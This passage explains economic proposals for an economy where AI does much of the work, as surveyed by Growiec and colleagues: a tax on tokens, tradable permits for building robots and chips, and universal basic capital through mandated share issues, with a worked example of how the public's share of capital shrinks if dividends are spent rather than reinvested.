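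Two other proposals in the survey also leave ownership unchanged. One is a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Growiec and colleagues expect it to raise less money over time, because software is easy to copy and most income will go to the owners of scarce chips and robots. The other would require companies to buy tradable permits before building robots or chips, which is harder to evade than a tax on existing machines.

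Governments could create universal basic capital by requiring large companies to issue new shares to the public. If a company with 100 shares issues 25 more, the public owns a fifth of it. A one-time issue doesn't reduce the return on later investment, but investors may hold back if they expect another. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, or inequality would return.

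They also argue that payments from universal basic capital would automatically keep pace with the total capital stock. This is true only if the public reinvests as large a share of its income from capital as private owners do. Suppose the public owns half of all capital, everything earns 10 per cent, and private owners reinvest nine-tenths of their income. If the public spends all its dividends, its share falls from a half to about a tenth in 25 years. To keep its half, it can spend only 1 per cent of its holdings a year. It could spend more and still keep its half if the government also taxed the largest private fortunes enough to slow their growth.
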